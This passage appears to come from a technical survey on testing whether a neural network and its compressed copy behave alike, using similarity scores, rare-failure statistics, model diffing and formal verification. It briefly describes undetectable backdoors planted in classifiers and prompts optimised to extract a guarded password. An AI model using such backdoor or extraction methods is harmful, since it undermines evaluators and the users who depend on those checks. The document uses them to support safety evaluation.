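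Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose programs they already knew. They wrote six programs for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and turned each into 100 Transformers. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between networks that used the same program, but the average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

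Researchers compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Similarity scores between models averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is right, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to learn how one with 2.8 billion does the task.

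The experiment with the six programs is the better evidence. In the other experiment, the models that share an algorithm also share a developer and training data, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Middling scores are also hard to interpret. In another test, GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction scored 0.48 against its own method for naming parts of speech, slightly above the average among the sorting programs. Computing the score also requires finding the circuit first, and the result depends on how strongly the tester alters the components outside it.

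### Several explanations for one network

A causal test may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It was small enough for them to search through the possible explanations:

- 85 different subsets of the network computed XOR perfectly on their own.
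- Each subset had an average of about 536 valid readings in terms of logic gates.
- Two different algorithms both reached a perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, but still far more than one. So when models are compared, two networks can both pass the test for an algorithm even if only one of them, or neither, uses it.

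One reply is that an explanation only has to predict and control the network's behaviour, so having several explanations is harmless. This is reasonable for someone who wants to transfer a steering method between models and can check that it works. It is less satisfactory for predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, where the explanations may give different predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to cover every part of the network or justify each omission. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough. They acknowledge that their networks are very small, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

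Sun and Toneva compare whole sets of implementations instead of single explanations. Two models can match even if neither has a unique explanation, as long as every explanation that fits one also fits the other. But their theory shows that networks that differ greatly inside can fit the same very coarse description, in which case similar activations reveal little about whether two models share that description.

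### Alignments that can fit anything

The learned alignment can also produce a false match, as a trained stitch can. Under fairly mild assumptions, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some alignment makes them match. A hidden layer usually keeps enough information to identify the input exactly, so a sufficiently powerful alignment can identify the input and set whatever activations make the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts.

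A model that has learned nothing can get a perfect score for interchange intervention accuracy. Language models with random weights reached 100% on indirect object identification when the test used a flexible nonlinear map.

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search does. In the experiments with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, so the restriction helps. But it can miss a real match if a model encodes something nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that models sometimes do. Researchers could also report how the score rises with the complexity of the map, but they never agreed on the right trade-off when the same problem came up with probes.

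Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is therefore sensible, but it isn't sufficient, because the random models got their perfect scores on held-out examples. A tester should also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, and distrust any alignment whose accuracy isn't clearly higher than the random network's.

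### Features outside the test

Both methods cover only what the tester examines. A crosscoder usually describes one layer, and the ones that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained left about 18% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a feature that accounts for little of the variance can still control a model's answers. An interchange intervention tests only the quantities included in the tester's hypothesis.

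Khanzadeh and colleagues tried to use a limited number of interventions to get a guarantee about the rest. Their method starts with every candidate description that fits the observed data. It repeatedly picks an intervention on which the candidates disagree and discards the candidates that predict the wrong result. It stops when no permitted intervention can separate the remaining candidates. This took an average of 13.6 interventions per picture, and the guarantee always held when the true description was among the candidates.

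The guarantee could fail without warning when every candidate was wrong about the same thing. The researchers built networks that ignored an internal unit that every candidate treated as important. Because the candidates agreed about that unit, testing it could not help the method distinguish between them. With the widest range of interventions, 97% of the runs that allowed changes to the unit ended in a false guarantee. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

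Random checks of this kind are a practical way to address the coverage problem. For crosscoders, a tester can also measure, as Minder and colleagues did, how much of the behavioural difference lies in the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. If that share is large, the tester can't rule out an important difference, even if every feature in the dictionary matches.

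## Disagreements too rare for a test set

Random checks are likely to miss rare differences between two representations. A tester can calculate how rare a difference must be to be missed by a given number of checks.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a tester sends n prompts to a model and its copy and finds no disagreement, such as a dangerous request that the original refuses and the copy answers. If the models disagree on a share p of all prompts, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

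(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If there are no disagreements in 1,000 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts without a disagreement. One disagreement in n prompts raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Unlike an equivalence test on average accuracy, this bound includes disagreements that cancel out in the average.

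The bound holds only if the prompts are independent draws from the traffic the copy will receive. If 1,000 prompts consist of 20 requests in 50 wordings each, and the wording seldom changes the outcome, the tester learns little more than 20 prompts would show, and the bound for 20 prompts is about 14%.

Now suppose the copy misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but a million uses will contain about ten. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a formula for this situation. If a rare kind of input makes up a share r of the total, the chance that m test inputs include none of it and N uses include at least one is

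(1 − r)ᵐ [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] ≈ e^(−mr) (1 − e^(−Nr)).

In the example, this is 0.990 × 0.99995, or about 0.99. The table shows how slowly it falls as the test grows.

| Test prompts | Chance that the test contains no failure and a million uses contain at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |

The example applies to a wide range of disagreement rates. With 1,000 test prompts and a million uses, the chance that a disagreement never appears in the test but appears at least once in use is above 90% for every rate between about one in 9,500 and one in 430,000.

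A tester who knows which kind of prompt to worry about can use far fewer prompts by sampling that kind directly. Suppose that kind makes up one prompt in 100,000, and the tester writes 300 typical examples and finds no disagreement. The disagreement rate within that kind is then at most about 1%, so it accounts for at most one disagreement in ten million prompts overall. The tester needs the 300,000 prompts only when they don't know which kind to sample.

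### Forecasting from near misses

Recording only whether each reply was harmful discards information, because a harmless reply may have been a near miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to forecast failures that a test set is too small to contain. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that a reply sampled from the model shows the behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

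Their method extrapolates from the riskiest test queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high. For the i-th highest, this is about i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share as a function of the score.
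4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

A straight line here means that −log p for the riskiest of n queries falls as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻² and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. A test that sampled one reply to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harmful replies, but the riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000 would get a harmful reply about 10% of the time.

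Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, though not all. Jones and colleagues tested the idea on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries per substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, with as few as 100 test queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

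Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method tends to overestimate because, even if the tail is perfectly straight, scatter in the top ten scores of a small sample makes the fitted line too steep on average. For a hundredfold extrapolation, the average forecast equals the highest score expected in a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one. For a safety test, overestimating is better than underestimating.

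A tester could compare a model with its copy by making the forecast for both. Because the method is often wrong by a factor of ten, it can't establish that the two have the same tail, but it could help the tester spot a copy whose risk rises much faster with scale.

#### Cheaper estimates for a single query

The probability that a prompt elicits a harmful reply is hard to measure by repeated sampling when it is low, because a reply with a probability of one in 10,000 seldom appears in 1,000 tries. Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws replies from an altered model that produces harmful replies more often, then gives those replies less weight to compensate. Suppose the altered model produces harmful replies one time in ten, and each of them is 1,000 times as likely as under the original model. About 100 of 1,000 samples will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of a reply,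 so together they count as 0.1 harmful replies in 1,000, or one in 10,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for most queries on a benchmark of harmful requests, 1,000 samples drawn in this way gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

This makes rare replies to a known query easier to measure, but the tester must already have the query. Engineers estimate the probability of rare failures in physical systems by changing the inputs in small steps towards failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is hard to do with text because text is discrete, so its method makes the small steps in the model's activations instead.

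### Inputs unlike any in the test

The forecast fails if deployment contains a kind of input that the test set lacks. Suppose ordinary requests have low scores that lie on a line, and one request in 100,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 requests will probably contain only ordinary ones. The line will fit their scores perfectly but have no connection with the trick. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecaster wouldn't help, because the ordinary requests contain almost no information about how the model responds to the trick.

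They built such a case with a model instructed never to reveal a password. Most of the prompts were moderately persuasive attempts to extract it, but 0.32% had endings that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimised ones, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, and the forecasts were too low.

The method also underestimated the risk on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the next 2,050. Unseen kinds of prompt could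 explain these errors, but so could a tail that curves upwards.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its worst scores lie closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. But the training produces a third model, which needs its own comparison if the goal is to judge whether two models match.

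### Searching for disagreements

A tester can search for rare disagreements by running both models over a large body of text and ranking the places where they differ most. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) ranks them by the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, divided by the sum of their entropies, which measure how uncertain each model is. The division favours places where the models confidently disagree over places where neither has a clear preference.

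The search mostly found differences in formatting, such as one model using Markdown headings for a list of options where the other used bold type. A large divergence at one token evidently doesn't mean the difference matters.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for groups of similar contexts, instead of single tokens, where one model predicts the text better than the other. Examples include the word "were" in "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. An average over the whole text would hide these differences. But both methods, like the feature-level crosscoder searches described earlier, can find only differences that show up in the text supplied.

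A tester can go beyond existing text by optimising a prompt step by step to make the copy misbehave. This search can find a failure that random sampling would need billions of prompts to reach. Jones and colleagues describe two ways it can mislead. It may find a prompt so strange that no user would ever send it, or it may miss a common failure because it varies the wrong part of the prompt or gets stuck.

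A disagreement found by searching proves that two models differ, but it gives no estimate of how often users will encounter the difference. If the search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the search. The 3/n bound has no equivalent here because the prompts are not a random sample.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that someone can alter any classifier so that no one who queries both versions without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which they differ. Accidental damage from compression isn't designed to avoid detection, so a search that finds no disagreement is better evidence of a match when the tester made the copy than when it came from an untrusted supplier.

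### Proving that two networks agree

A proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody thought to test. Two networks f and f′ are ε-equivalent over a region X if

‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ < ε for every x in X.

The double bars stand for a distance, often the largest difference in any one output. The region is usually a box, where each input number can vary within a fixed range. A box contains far more inputs than anyone could test, so the proof has to cover them all at once.

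Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output, and a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers:

- Original: h₁ = ReLU(2.1x) and h₂ = ReLU(−1.9x), with output 0.9h₁ + h₂.
- Copy: h₁′ = ReLU(2x) and h₂′ = ReLU(−2x), with output h₁′ + h₂′.

The obvious method, bounding each network separately, gives a useless bound on the difference between their outputs, because it allows one network to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest, even though both receive the same x. The original's output is between 0 and 3.79 and the copy's is between 0 and 4, so this method shows only that the copy's output minus the original's is between −3.79 and 4.

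Differential verification follows the difference itself through the layers:

1. Before the ReLU, the copy's first neuron differs from the original's by 2x − 2.1x = −0.1x, and its second by −2x + 1.9x = −0.1x. Both differences are between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the differences h₁′ − h₁ and h₂′ − h₂ are also between −0.1 and 0.1.
3. The outputs differ by (h₁′ − h₁) + (h₂′ − h₂) + 0.1h₁, where the last term comes from rounding 0.9 up to 1. Since h₁ is between 0 and 2.1, the total is between −0.2 and 0.41.

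This is much tighter than before, but it doesn't prove ε-equivalence for ε = 0.25. The usual next step is to split the region and repeat the calculation on each part. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is zero in both networks, and the bounds become −0.1 and 0.21. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is zero in both, and the bounds are 0 and 0.1. The bounds on both parts are within ±0.25, which proves ε-equivalence.

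Keeping formulas instead of numbers gives an even tighter bound. For positive x, the difference is −0.1x + 0.21x = 0.11x, so it can't exceed 0.11.

The calculation bounds the difference at every layer, so it also limits how far apart the two hidden representations can be, neuron by neuron. This is a stronger statement than a similarity score, but it requires the neurons to correspond, as they do in a quantized copy.

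*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improves on an earlier tool, ReluDiff, for neurons that may be on or off depending on the input. At these neurons, ReluDiff replaced the formula for the difference between the two networks with plain numbers. NeuroDiff bounds the difference with sloping planes, which keep part of the formula, and introduces new variables for some neurons so that errors can cancel in later layers. The paper illustrates this with a network of two inputs, four hidden neurons and one output, and a copy with rounded weights.

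| Method | Bounds on the difference in output |
|---|---|
| Each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping planes only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with new variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

### Why proofs are hard to scale

Each ReLU neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases that a proof may have to consider. With 84 such neurons, there are up to 2⁸⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Better methods avoid checking most of them, but *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning et al., 2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent is coNP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast for every pair. Once someone finds a disagreement, it is easy to confirm by running both networks. But proving that none exists is as hard as proving that a logical formula has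 no solution, and every known method for that takes exponential time in the worst case.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and comparing a network with a copy whose weights are slightly rounded is much easier. NeuroDiff compared networks with copies whose weights had 16 bits instead of 32. The tests included 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. On an output scale of −0.5 to 0.5, it proved that the two networks' outputs agree to within 0.05 for every property tested, and to within 0.01 for all but five.

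The largest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Each proof for this network covered a single image and variations on it. When 24 randomly chosen pixels out of 784 could take any value, NeuroDiff finished 99 of 100 proofs within half an hour each. With 27 pixels, it finished 83. A hundred such proofs cover a huge number of images but leave out nearly all the other digits people might write.

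### Agreement where the original is confident

To cover larger regions, the tester has to check a property that is likely to hold there. Compressed classifiers nearly always give a different label from the original classifier somewhere in a large region, because some inputs lie close to the boundary between two labels. A small bound on the difference in outputs doesn't guarantee matching labels for those inputs, since any difference can change the label.

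Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, therefore require the copy to choose the same label as the original only where the original is confident, meaning on every input in the region for which it gives some label a probability of at least δ. That label's raw score then exceeds every other label's by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If each of the copy's scores differs from the original's by less than half that gap, or about 1.1, the copy must choose the same label, so a bound on the difference is now enough to guarantee agreement.

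Teuber and colleagues tested their tool, VeryDiff, on pruned networks, which have had some weights removed. The networks classify jets of particles at the Large Hadron Collider and must be small enough to respond in real time. The input regions were boxes several measurements wide, set by the spread of the normalised data, rather than tiny neighbourhoods of known examples. VeryDiff completed 77 proofs, while a leading general-purpose verifier completed 18. On the proofs both completed, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast.

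Some of the guarantees are very weak. For three networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the original was at least 99.99999% confident. If the original is seldom that confident, the copy can satisfy the definition while disagreeing with the original almost everywhere. The approach also relies on the original's confidence being meaningful.

### The distance to language models

Later work has extended these methods, but they are still far from handling a full language model. *MUC-G4* (2025) saves time by reusing parts of a proof about the original network to verify a compressed one. More of the proof carried over to quantized copies than to pruned ones, probably because rounding rarely changes which neurons are active. *SimCert* (2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee of similar behaviour instead of a certain one.

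*BlockCert* (2025) works with real language models, including the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. It bounds the error from replacing a model's blocks, the repeated units of a Transformer, with extracted versions. The method measures each block's error eᵢ separately and uses a constant Lᵢ, an upper limit on how much block i can magnify a difference in its input. Later blocks can magnify an earlier block's error, so the method multiplies each eᵢ by the L of every later block, then adds the results to get the total bound.

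Suppose a network has 22 blocks with an error of 0.01 each. If no block magnifies differences, the total error is at most 0.22. If each block can double them, the bound is about 42,000, which is too large to be useful. *BlockCert* includes a computer-checked proof of the rule for combining errors, but it measures the block errors on a set of recorded inputs and explicitly doesn't claim a guarantee for all inputs.

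With text, it is also unclear what region a proof should cover. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. Verifiers can handle a small ball around the vectors that represent one sentence, but that ball may contain no other sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds more meaningful regions from sets of paraphrases. In a test on BERT-tiny, these regions, unlike a small ball, revealed a difference between two attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The paper's certificates extend to models about the size of GPT-2, but they cover the internal workings of one model near particular inputs and don't bound the difference between two models.
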